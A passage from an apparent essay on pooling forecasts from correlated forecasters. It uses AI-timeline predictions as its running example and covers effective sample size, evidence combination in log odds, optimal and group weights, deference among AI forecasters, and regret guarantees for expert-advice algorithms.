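Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of forecasters provides more information than two independent ones. The model behind this formula goes back to Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). Clemen and Winkler derived the limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and called them "remarkably low". An expert whose errors correlate with those of the existing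 experts usually adds very little, according to Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991).

The limit exists because each forecaster's error has a shared part, with variance *rs*², and a personal part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging more forecasters cancels more of the personal errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the errors of A, B and C have a correlation of 0.5, the three provide as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters, and adding seven more analysts who study METR's charts would raise that only to 1.8.

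Economists have enough past forecasts to measure these correlations. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which averaged 38 participants over that period. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, the correlation that best fits the data is 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, 38 forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.5 to 1.7 for inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasters.

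The formula fits the survey almost perfectly, but it doesn't require every pair of economists to be equally correlated. Diebold and colleagues prove that it always gives the average result over all possible groups of a given size, as long as *s*² is the average variance and *r* is the average covariance divided by that variance. Particular groups can do much better or worse than this average, so an organisation that can choose its forecasters may gain more than the formula suggests by finding one with different evidence.

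A high correlation also does not prove that the economists copied one another. They tended to forecast too much growth when the economy was entering a recession, most dramatically at the start of the pandemic. Even forecasters with separate evidence would all have missed a shock that nobody could foresee. Likewise, an unexpected ban on large training runs could make A, B, C and D all too high. Consulting forecasters who use different measurements can reduce the error that comes from relying on one set, but no choice of forecasters can remove the error caused by an unforeseeable shock.

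### Counting the same evidence more than once

Shared evidence can greatly change the combined probability of a yes-or-no event. Suppose A, B and C each started with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, before seeing any evidence. A's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, so A's evidence multiplied the odds by 6. B's evidence multiplied them by 4 and C's by 2.67.

If the three forecasters have separate evidence, the organisation should apply all three factors. The odds become 0.25 × 6 × 4 × 2.67 = 16, a probability of 94%. If all three have read the same evidence and disagree only about its strength, the organisation should count that evidence once, using the geometric mean of their three factors, which is 4. The odds then become 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

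The 94% can be right even though the most confident forecaster said only 60%, because none of the forecasters had seen the others' evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that if forecasters have different information and use it accurately, a pooling rule whose result always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts, such as an average, will in practice always lose or distort some of their information.

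A, B and C probably fall between the two extremes. In a standard model, each forecaster sees a normally distributed signal, and any two signals have a correlation of *r*. The organisation should then raise the average factor of 4 to the power of the effective number. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.5, and 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8. The odds become 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%.

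These results depend heavily on the starting probability. If the forecasters had started at 50%, A's evidence would favour the event as strongly as C's counts against it, and the combined forecast would be 50% whether or not they shared evidence. If they had started at 5%, separate evidence would imply 99.7%. An organisation that wants to combine evidence this way must therefore ask each forecaster for their starting probability, since these may differ.

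Sometimes the organisation can identify the shared evidence and estimate its strength. Suppose everyone agrees that METR's measurements multiply the odds by 3. A's remaining evidence must then multiply them by 2, B's by 1.33 and C's by 0.89. Counting METR's measurements once, along with each forecaster's remaining evidence, gives odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.33 × 0.89 = 1.78, or 64%.

The combined probability can also fall below every individual forecast. Suppose METR's measurements multiply the odds by 6 instead. They then account for everything A knows. B and C have seen the same measurements but give lower probabilities, so they must have private evidence against the event. That evidence multiplies the odds by 0.67 for B and 0.44 for C. The combined odds are 0.25 × 6 × 0.67 × 0.44 = 0.44, or 31%, although no forecaster gave less than 40%. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987)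 studies how to combine opinions that depend on shared information, for both yes-or-no events and quantities, and also reports surprising results.

### The best weights for two forecasters

If an organisation knows how accurate its forecasters are and how their errors are related, it can calculate the weights that make the combined error smallest. Bates and Granger published the method in 1969. Consider two forecasters whose errors average zero, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *r*. If the first gets a weight of *w* and the other gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

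*w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rs*₁*s*₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

*w* = (*s*₂² − *rs*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂).

Suppose two forecasters predict a date. The steady forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of one year, the noisy forecaster's have a standard deviation of two years, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The steady forecaster's weight is (4 − 1.6)/(5 − 3.2) = 1.33, so the noisy forecaster's is −0.33.

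Giving the noisy forecaster a negative weight can be right because that forecaster exaggerates the steady one's errors. With these figures, when the steady forecaster is a year too late, the noisy one is on average 1.6 years too late. A later date from the noisy forecaster than from the steady one is therefore a sign that both are too late. If the steady forecaster says 2035 and the noisy one says 2041, the best combined forecast is 2033, which is earlier than either.

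The combined forecast has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the steady forecaster alone and 2.05 for the plain average. The noisy forecaster's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds *s*₁/*s*₂, which is 0.5 here. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain that high positive correlations drive weights below zero in Bates and Granger's method. Most researchers ignore negative weights or replace them with zero. *Too similar to combine?* finds that this practice has merits but is not optimal.

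Negative weights on probabilities can produce impossible values. For example, giving D's 5% a weight of 1.33 and A's 60% a weight of −0.33 yields −13%. An organisation using such weights would have to apply them to dates or log odds instead.

### Why equal weights often win

Equal weights tend to beat supposedly optimal ones, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* attributes much of the problem to the fact that small changes in the data can produce very different weights.

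Suppose, for example, that the organisation estimates the correlation between the steady and noisy forecasters' errors at 0.8. It uses the weights that would be optimal at that correlation, 1.33 for the steady forecaster and −0.33 for the noisy one. If the true correlation is 0.2, the combined error has a variance of 1.87, compared with 1.45 for equal weights and 1 for the steady forecaster alone. Equal weights give a lower variance than the estimated weights whenever the true correlation is below 0.35.

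A mistake this large is quite possible with a short record. If ten past forecasts showed a correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from 0.34 to 0.95. The organisation would also have to estimate the two standard deviations. With four forecasters, it would have to estimate four standard deviations and six correlations. A, B, C and D have no record on the end of human AI research.

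Averaging helped much more in Bates and Granger's original example. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the figures, which come from two statistical methods for forecasting monthly airline traffic in 1953. The methods had average squared errors of 196 and 188, and a plain average of their forecasts reduced this to 150. The listed errors have a correlation of about 0.56. Had they been uncorrelated, averaging would have reduced the figure to 96, so the overlap removed more than half of the possible benefit even in the example that launched this field.

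Liu and Vasnev reduced the figure further, from 150 to 103, by adding half of each month's error to the next month's forecast. Their method relies on errors' tendency to persist. But it needs a series of recent errors, and in their tests on economic data the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts made four quarters ahead. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to adjust for forecasters' shared underestimation of past progress.

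Estimation error only partly explains the puzzle. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that researchers often screen out poor forecasts before they test any weights, so the remaining forecasts deserve roughly equal weight anyway. Old data may also be a poor guide after the process being forecast has changed. And researchers may be less likely to mention the plain average when it does badly.

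A combined forecast can aim to match the best forecaster, or to beat all of them by finding the best weighted combination. Suppose there are *K* forecasters and *T* past outcomes. When *T* is larger than *K*², the unavoidable extra error from searching for the best weighted combination is of the order of *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T*, while the extra error from trying to match the best individual is of the order of log(*K*)/*T*. With four forecasters and forty outcomes, the first is about seven times the second, ignoring the constants that these expressions omit. An organisation with a short record would do well to aim only to match its best forecaster.

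Equal weights are still unsafe when forecasts are redundant. Diebold and colleagues show that equal weights are optimal if all the forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. A, B, C and D don't meet that condition, because A, B and C share data that D does not use. Qian and colleagues warn that adding a redundant forecast can substantially change how well the plain average performs. If the organisation hired someone who copied A's 60%, its average would rise from 38.75% to 43% with no new information, and ten such copies would raise it to 54%.

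### Weighting by group

A simple remedy is to group forecasters who have the same evidence, average the forecasts within each group, and then average the results. A, B and C average 50%, and D forecasts 5%, so the combined forecast is 27.5%. This method doesn't require estimates of correlations, but it gives A, B and C together exactly the weight of one forecaster.

The organisation can also choose weights between equal weights and group weights. If all four forecasters are equally accurate and D's errors are unrelated to the others', the group of three should get a weight of *m*/(*m* + 1), where *m* is its effective number, and D should get 1/(*m* + 1). This rule applies to estimates with errors, such as dates, so it is only a rough guide for probabilities.

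The table gives the results for different correlations between A, B and C. The columns headed "evidence combined" use the earlier method of multiplying odds, with everyone starting from 20%. D's 5% means D's evidence multiplied the odds by 0.21.

| Correlation between A, B and C | Effective number | A, B and C only, evidence combined | All four, weighted average | All four, evidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
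| 0 | 3 | 94% | 38.75% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 83% | 35.7% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 55% | 29.1% | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 27.5% | 17% |

The weighted average changes by 11 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while the probability from combining the evidence changes by 60. In the bottom row, the evidence from A, B and C multiplies the odds by 4 and D's evidence divides them by almost 5, so the result is slightly below the 20% everyone started with. An organisation with a 20% threshold for taking the precaution would take it in every row if it averaged the forecasts, but if it combined the evidence, it would take it unless A, B and C had exactly the same evidence.

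The grouping is itself open to doubt, because somebody has to decide what counts as the same evidence, and reasonable people will divide the forecasters differently. Suppose A assumes that growth in task length is speeding up, while B and C assume a constant rate. An analyst who thinks this assumption matters more than the data might put A in a separate group. The three groups would then have forecasts of 60%, 45% and 5%, which average 36.7%.

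A faction can also game the groups by making its forecasters appear to rely on different evidence, perhaps by having one of them cite a new dataset that has little effect on the forecast. Equal weights have a similar problem, because a faction can gain influence by adding forecasters who agree with it. The organisation can limit gaming of the groups by choosing them before it sees any forecasts and by publishing the result under two or three plausible groupings. If all of these lead to the same decision, the organisation doesn't need to settle which grouping is right.

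A more serious problem is that grouping doubles D's weight from 25% to 50% because nobody else uses D's evidence, which doesn't make D accurate. Suppose A, B and C together provide only as much information as one forecaster, but D's errors have twice the standard deviation of theirs. The best weights are then 80% for the group and 20% for D, which gives 41%. That is higher than the plain average of 38.75%, so grouping would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

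*Optimal Forecasting Groups* studies the same conflict between accuracy and independence when an organisation can choose whom to consult. It divides forecasters into types, with errors more correlated within a type than between types. The most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, but in a large group the type whose members' errors are least correlated should dominate, because averaging removes more of their error. Four forecasters are a small group, which suggests that the organisation should care at least as much about whether D's method is accurate as about whether it is different.

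Group weights are still a better starting point than equal weights for this organisation, because it knows that A, B and C use the same measurements and knows nothing about D's accuracy relative to theirs. But the 27.5% depends on an assumption about overlap, and the organisation should revise it if there is reason to think D is much better or worse than the others.

### Signs of dependence among AI forecasters

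Many forecasters of AI rely on METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that METR's trend in task length has flaws but calls it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had switched to a newer version of METR's data, included newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

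Their forecasts remained about two years apart, but both moved earlier by more than a year, largely because of the same new measurements. Long before the event, an organisation can check whether its own forecasters tend to revise at the same times and in the same direction. Shared revisions don't prove a mistake, since good evidence should persuade everyone who sees it.

Forecasters also influence one another directly. The AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the views of some respected researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research sooner than the project did. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, there would be good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This is sensible, but an organisation that averages the project's forecast with the researchers' own forecasts will count the researchers' opinions twice.

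In October 2022, 91 readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who developed the bio anchors model. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone ranked below the four of them.

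The analysts then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors model together, but acknowledged that other groupings were possible. Under this grouping, three of the six most common answers, including one of the top two, belong to a single cluster. Ninety-one people who read widely about AI would therefore be equivalent to far fewer than 91 independent forecasters.

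The survey is limited because anyone could answer it, respondents may have overstated how much they had thought the question through for themselves, and the results are four years old. Deferring is also hard to distinguish from thinking independently. One reader admitted that even views that felt like their own owed a great deal to knowing what Cotra and Kokotajlo had said. If that is common, the survey understates how much people depend on a few prominent forecasters.

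Fernandes (2026) explains in *Combining Combined Forecasts* why a prominent forecaster can distort an average even when everybody is unbiased. In his model, experts see some of their colleagues' estimates, update their own, and report them to a decision-maker who doesn't know who saw whose estimates.

He gives an example with three experts whose original estimates are 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. Suppose the expert who said 5 talks to both of the others, who do not talk to each other, and each expert then adopts the average of their own estimate and those they heard. The expert who said 1 moves to 3, the expert who said 3 moves to 4, and the expert who said 5 moves to 3. Their new average is 3.33. If the expert who said 1 had been the one who talked to both of the others, the average would have fallen to 2.67. In either case, nobody learned anything about the world, and the average changed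 only because the estimate of the expert who talked to both of the others was counted more heavily.

The effect is much larger with more people. Suppose ten independent, equally accurate forecasters include one celebrity. The celebrity averages all ten original estimates, and each of the other nine averages their own estimate with the celebrity's original one. If the organisation then takes a plain average of the ten reports, the celebrity's original estimate has a weight of 46% and each of the others has 6%. The result is only as accurate as the average of 4.1 independent forecasters.

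Fernandes finds that talking causes the least distortion when every expert talks to the same number of people. If the ten forecasters sat in a circle and each spoke only to their two neighbours, every original estimate would still have a weight of 10% in the final average. Among sparsely connected groups, the distortion is greatest when everyone talks only to one central person, which is roughly what happens when forecasters defer to a famous one.

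### Keeping forecasts separate

The easiest precaution is to collect a private forecast from each person before any discussion, which takes almost no effort. Once A, B and C have heard one another's views, the organisation can't recover what each would have said alone. Private forecasts prevent a meeting from adding another source of shared error, though they do not undo the effect of reading the same METR charts.

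The organisation should ask forecasters for their sources as well as their numbers. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people who repeat a forecast they haven't worked out themselves say where it came from, and that people ask others how they arrived at theirs. In one of the essay's sample statements, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's bio anchors model, without knowing whether they accept all its assumptions. In another, the speaker adopts Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about the question most. The two speakers might report similar dates, and a list of dates alone would make them look like independent forecasters who agree.

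A record of sources is most useful if it includes how much each source affected the forecast. The organisation could ask A, B and C what they would have said if METR had never published its measurements. In the earlier example, where the measurements multiplied the odds by 3, A would answer 33%, B 25% and C 18%. The organisation could then count METR's evidence once and arrive at 64%. The answers would be rough, because people may not be good at imagining what they would think without a chart they have studied for years. But they would still show whether METR's measurements account for most of a forecast or very little of it.

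Discussion can be valuable despite the risk of shared errors. A common format is the Delphi method, in which forecasters give anonymous estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates them, and everyone can revise, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or famous person to dominate, but a persuasive argument can still mislead everyone.

A successful Delphi exercise makes forecasters more correlated, but it can also make each of them more accurate. In the earlier rain example, one forecaster saw the wind and another saw the air pressure, and each said 70% when the right answer was 90%. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have said 90%. Both forecasts would have been better, even though their errors would have been identical and their effective number would have fallen to one. The effective number compares a group with independent forecasters of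 the same accuracy, so it can't show whether sharing evidence made each forecast more accurate.

The organisation therefore needs to know whether a set of forecasts was made before or after the forecasters exchanged evidence. Private forecasts based on different evidence may need extremizing, or some other method that combines the evidence. After a full exchange, each forecast already includes everyone's evidence, so an average is appropriate. If the organisation keeps the forecasts from before and after the exchange, it can also see who changed their forecast and why. If B and C move towards A's forecast after reading A's argument, their new forecasts are not additional support for it.

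An adversarial collaboration asks people who strongly disagree to investigate the reasons together. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one with 22 people on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither side had moved much towards the other.

That result suggests that the two camps interpret the same evidence through different assumptions about how the world works. If they disagreed mainly because one side had facts the other lacked, exchanging facts should have narrowed the disagreement. If the camps do share their evidence, multiplying it together would be a mistake, and the choice of pooling rule still matters. The linear pool of the two medians is 10%, while the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. The exercise mostly gives the organisation a clearer idea of which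 assumptions divide its forecasters, and so which forecasters belong in the same group.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models make it easy to collect many forecasts, but also easy to overestimate how many independent forecasters one has. An organisation could ask one model the same question a hundred times and average the answers. This would reduce random variation, but not errors that come from the model's training or from the documents in the prompt. If the correlation between the errors in any two answers were 0.9, a hundred answers would be worth about 1.1 independent ones.

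Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not by much, because companies train their models on much of the same public text, including METR's charts and forecasts based on them. A model trained on A's published forecast may repeat A's reasoning without mentioning A. The organisation should therefore ask models for their sources too, and group models that cite METR with A, B and C until it has a reason not to.

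The organisation can measure how often models make the same mistakes by giving them hundreds of questions whose answers became known after their training ended. A, B, C and D would never have time to answer that many. The measured correlation might not carry over to questions about the end of human AI research, since models that make different mistakes about elections and commodity prices could still share a mistaken view of AI. But the organisation would at least learn whether, on ordinary questions, five models are worth closer to five forecasters or to one.

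The organisation can also give each model different evidence and compare their forecasts. One model could receive only METR's measurements, another only company records of the kind D uses, and a third only data on chip supply. The models would still share whatever they learned in training, but if their forecasts differed greatly, the organisation would learn which evidence was causing its human forecasters to disagree.

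## What do regret guarantees promise when forecasting is repeated?

An organisation that asks its forecasters many questions can use the outcomes to decide whom to trust, without estimating anyone's accuracy or the correlation between their errors. It chooses starting weights, then moves weight towards the forecasters who do well. This provably keeps its total loss close to that of the best forecaster. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it limits only the total loss over many questions.

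### How the weights change

Learning theorists call this problem prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any forecaster. In each round, every forecaster announces a probability, and the organisation combines these into its own forecast. Once the outcome is known, the organisation records everyone's loss, including its own, and adjusts the forecasters' weights before the next round.

The usual adjustment is exponential weighting. If forecaster *i* has a weight of *w*ᵢ and suffers a loss of *ℓ*ᵢ, the new weight is

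*w*ᵢe^(−*ηℓ*ᵢ) / [*w*₁e^(−*ηℓ*₁) + … + *w*ₙe^(−*ηℓ*ₙ)].

The learning rate, *η*, controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. At zero they never change, and at a very high rate nearly all the weight goes to the forecaster with the lowest total loss so far. For log loss the natural choice is *η* = 1, because e^(−*ℓ*ᵢ) is then the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The organisation multiplies each weight by that probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Bayes' rule gives the same update for someone who believes that exactly one forecaster has the right probabilities, so the combined forecast is called a Bayesian mixture.

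Suppose A, B, C and D start with equal weights and answer a series of short-range questions. On the first question, they give the same probabilities as they gave for the end of human AI research, and the event in question happens. On the second, they give 70%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and the event does not happen.

| | A | B | C | D | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | |
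| First forecast (event happens) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 38.75% |
| Weight after first question | 38.7% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 3.2% | |
| Second forecast (event does not happen) | 70% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54.5% |
| Weight after second question | 25.5% | 28.4% | 39.7% | 6.4% | |
| Total log loss, in nats | 1.715 | 1.609 | 1.273 | 3.101 | 1.736 |

D lost most of its weight after one bad forecast, and a good forecast then doubled its remaining weight. The combined forecast did worse than A, B and C because it moved towards A and B just before both got a question wrong. Its regret relative to C, the best forecaster, is 0.463 nats.

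Hannan studied repeated decisions of this kind in the 1950s, and Cover found the best method for two forecasters in 1965. In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) credit Vovk and, independently, Littlestone and Warmuth with the method of multiplying weights. Freund and Schapire developed a general version called Hedge. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi later wrote the standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Exponential weighting is still used. For example, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses it to learn policies, the rules by which an AI system chooses its actions.

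### The proof for log loss

The Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds forecaster *i*'s by at most ln(1/*w*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is that forecaster's starting weight (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023). With four equally weighted forecasters, the bound is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, regardless of the number of questions.

Let *P*ᵢ(*t*) be the product of the probabilities that forecaster *i* gave to the actual outcomes of the first *t* rounds. The forecaster's total log loss is then −ln *P*ᵢ(*t*). Let *S*(*t*) be the weighted sum of these products,

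*S*(*t*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*t*).

Before the first round every product is 1, so *S*(0) = 1.

Before round *t*, forecaster *i* has weight *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*t* − 1)/*S*(*t* − 1). Multiplying this weight by the probability *i* gives the outcome of round *t* changes *P*ᵢ(*t* − 1) in the numerator to *P*ᵢ(*t*). Summing over all forecasters gives the combined forecast's probability for that outcome, which is *S*(*t*)/*S*(*t* − 1).

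When the organisation multiplies these probabilities over all *T* rounds, every intermediate term cancels and only *S*(*T*) remains. The combined forecast's total log loss is therefore −ln *S*(*T*). Because *S*(*T*) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them, *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*T*). It follows that

−ln *S*(*T*) ≤ −ln *P*ᵢ(*T*) + ln(1/*w*ᵢ),

which is the claim.

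In the example, the four products are 0.18, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.045. Their average is 0.17625, and the negative logarithm of that average is 1.736, as shown in the table.

The same algebra shows that regret relative to forecaster *i*, meaning the combined loss minus *i*'s loss, exactly equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of *i*'s final weight to its starting weight. C's weight rose from 25% to 39.7%, so regret relative to C is ln(0.397/0.25), or 0.463. Regret therefore approaches its limit of 1.39 only if one forecaster ends up with almost all the weight.

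The guarantee is weaker relative to forecasters with smaller starting weights. If the organisation gave A, B and C one-sixth each and D one-half, as in the earlier grouping, its loss could exceed D's by at most 0.69 nats but could exceed A's by as much as 1.79 nats.

### The Hedge bound

Hedge covers a much wider range of losses, but its guarantee is weaker. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and be convex, meaning that the loss of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the forecasters' losses. Squared loss and absolute loss (the distance between the forecast and the outcome) both qualify, but log loss doesn't because it has no maximum.

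With *N* equally weighted forecasters and a learning rate of √(8 ln *N*/*T*), total regret after *T* rounds is at most √(*T* ln *N*/2). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes this version to Freund and Schapire.

The proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* tracks the total of the weights before rescaling. This total starts at *N*, and after *T* rounds it equals the sum of e^(−*ηL*ᵢ) over all forecasters, where *L*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s total loss. If the best forecaster's total loss is *L*\*, the sum is at least e^(−*ηL*\*), so the total's logarithm falls by at most *ηL*\* + ln *N*.

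The organisation's own loss limits the change from the other side. In each round, an inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the logarithm changes by at most −*η* times the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, plus *η*²/8. Convexity allows the organisation's own loss to replace that average. If its total loss is *L*, the logarithm has changed by at most −*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8. Putting the two limits together gives

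*L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

As the learning rate rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The right-hand side is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the learning rate and the bound above.

For four forecasters, the guaranteed average regret per round falls below 0.05 after 278 rounds. The learning rate is then about 0.2, so a forecaster with the largest possible loss in one round loses only 18% of their weight relative to someone with no loss. Halving the guaranteed average regret takes four times as many rounds. Adding forecasters increases the required number of rounds much more slowly, and 400 forecasters would need 1,199 rounds to get below 0.05.

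The organisation has to know *T* in advance to set this learning rate, but it may not know how many questions it will eventually ask. It can instead lower the rate each round, using √(8 ln *N*/*t*) in round *t*. This doubles the main term of the bound, and the guarantee for four forecasters then takes 1,126 rounds to fall below 0.05. A shorter proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also has a bound twice as large, √(2*T* ln *N*), even though it assumes a known *T*.

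These are worst cases, and regret can be much lower when one forecaster is very good. If the organisation knew the best forecaster's total loss, *L*\*, in advance, it could choose a learning rate that keeps regret below √(2*L*\* ln *N*) + ln *N*. With four forecasters and a best total loss of 10, this limit is 6.7, while the general bound at 278 rounds is 13.9. The general bound is also somewhat pessimistic for small groups. Gravin and colleagues show that the best possible method for two forecasters has a worst-case regret of about √(*T*/2π), roughly a third below the Hedge figure.

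### Why squared loss does better than absolute loss

For squared loss, Vovk's aggregating algorithm has a regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. It keeps the exponential weights but replaces the weighted average with a more careful choice of forecast.

For each possible outcome *y*, the organisation calculates an allowance,

*g*(*y*) = −(1/*η*) ln[*w*₁e^(−*ηℓ*₁(*y*)) + … + *w*ₙe^(−*ηℓ*ₙ(*y*))],

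where *ℓ*ᵢ(*y*) is the loss that forecaster *i* would suffer if *y* happened. It then picks a forecast whose loss is no greater than the allowance under either outcome. When such a forecast always exists, the loss is called *η*-mixable. The allowances add up over the rounds just as the log losses did, and the same cancellation shows that regret is at most (ln *N*)/*η*.

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, give the values for yes-or-no events. Log loss is 1-mixable, so the regret bound is again ln *N*, and the algorithm reduces to Bayesian updating (*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, 2014). Squared loss is 2-mixable, so its regret is at most (ln *N*)/2, or 0.69 for four forecasters. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, give a bound of ln *N*, which is consistent because their version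 of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and is therefore twice as large.

A plain average of the organisation's forecasts can exceed the loss allowance. With *η* = 2 and equal weights on 60%, 50%, 40% and 5%, the allowance is 0.351 if the event happens and 0.176 if it does not. Only forecasts between 40.8% and 41.9% stay within both allowances. The plain average is 38.75%, which would have a squared loss of 0.375 if the event happened, above the 0.351 allowed. *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) proves that no formula based only on the weighted average can always stay within both allowances.

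An organisation that prefers a simple weighted average can still have a fixed, though looser, limit on its regret. The average guarantees this limit if the loss has a stronger property called exp-concavity, which *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) describes as a special case of mixability. Squared loss has this property only for learning rates up to 1/2, so the limit becomes 2 ln *N*, or 2.77 for four forecasters.

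Under absolute loss, regret has no fixed limit. Suppose one forecaster always says 0%, another always says 100%, and a fair coin decides each outcome. Whatever the organisation forecasts, its expected absolute loss is 0.5 per round, or 50 after 100 rounds. Whichever forecaster did better over those rounds will have lost about 46 on average, which is about 4 less. After 10,000 rounds the expected gap is about 40, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of rounds.

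Under squared loss, the organisation can say 50% and lose only 0.25 per round, while each forecaster loses 0.5 on average, so these two forecasters cause no regret in the long run. Forecasters closer to 50% are harder to beat. If one always says 50% plus a small amount *h* and the other 50% minus *h*, the luckier one gains on average about 0.8*h*√*T* from luck but loses *h*²*T* by being away from 50%. Its net gain over always saying 50% is at most about 0.16, however large *T* is. Haussler and colleagues use a version of this argument with many forecasters to show that the constant of 1/2 in the squared-loss bound cannot be lower.

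They trace the problem with absolute loss to how it treats a 50% belief. Someone who gives an event an even chance expects the same absolute loss from every possible forecast, so they gain nothing by hedging. Under squared loss and log loss, only a forecast of 50% minimizes their expected loss. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) analysed a closely related case, in which the learner predicts yes or no and is scored on its expected number of mistakes.

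The table compares the guarantees for four forecasters. Regret in nats isn't directly comparable to regret in squared loss, so the last column shows only how quickly each guarantee tightens.

| Loss and method | Limit on total regret | Rounds until the limit per round is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, aggregating algorithm | 0.69 | 14 |
| Log loss, Bayesian mixture | 1.39 nats | 28 |
| Squared loss, weighted average | 2.77 | 56 |
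| Any convex loss from 0 to 1, *T* known | 0.83√*T* | 278 |
| Any convex loss from 0 to 1, *T* unknown | 1.67√*T* + 0.42 | 1,126 |

Chernov and Vovk describe a method that limits regret under log loss and squared loss at once, so the organisation doesn't have to choose between them. It treats each forecaster as two, one for each loss. With four forecasters, the limits rise only to 2.08 nats for log loss and 1.04 for squared loss.

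### What the proofs do not assume

None of these proofs uses a probability model of the world. The outcomes don't have to follow a stable pattern, and the forecasters don't have to be independent, competent or honest. Even if an opponent who knew the organisation's method chose every forecast and every outcome to make its regret as large as possible, that regret would stay within the limit.

Unlike the methods for correlated forecasters, regret guarantees don't depend on correlations that the organisation can't observe. The limit on regret would be the same even if A, B and C shared every error, although duplicates can still distort the starting weights. If D shaded its forecasts to influence the organisation, it would lose weight for bad forecasts, and good ones would do no harm.

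The guarantees hold only if the organisation fixes the list of forecasters, collects every forecast before the outcome is known, and, in the basic version, learns each outcome before the next round. Forecasters can still skip questions. Chernov and Vovk prove that the organisation can have the same limit on its regret relative to each forecaster, counting only the questions that forecaster chose to answer. D could then answer only questions about AI inside companies without losing weight for skipping those about chip supply.

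Vovk and Zhdanov tested the aggregating algorithm on the odds that four bookmakers offered for 10,087 tennis matches between 2004 and 2007. On their scale, the limit on regret was 1.39 for the entire period, or about 0.00014 per match. The algorithm's total loss stayed close to the best bookmaker's, and the theoretical limit was rather tight. The algorithm's loss also stayed close to that of the best of eight bookmakers on 6,473 English football matches, although one of the eight was clearly worse than the rest. Bookmakers can see one another's odds, so their errors were presumably highly correlated, but this did not affect the guarantee.

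### Close to the best forecaster, but perhaps far from the truth

An organisation with low regret can still forecast much less accurately than its forecasters' combined evidence would allow. With equal starting weights, the Bayesian mixture can never beat whichever forecaster turns out to be best, because *S*(*T*) is an average of the forecasters' products and cannot exceed the largest of them.

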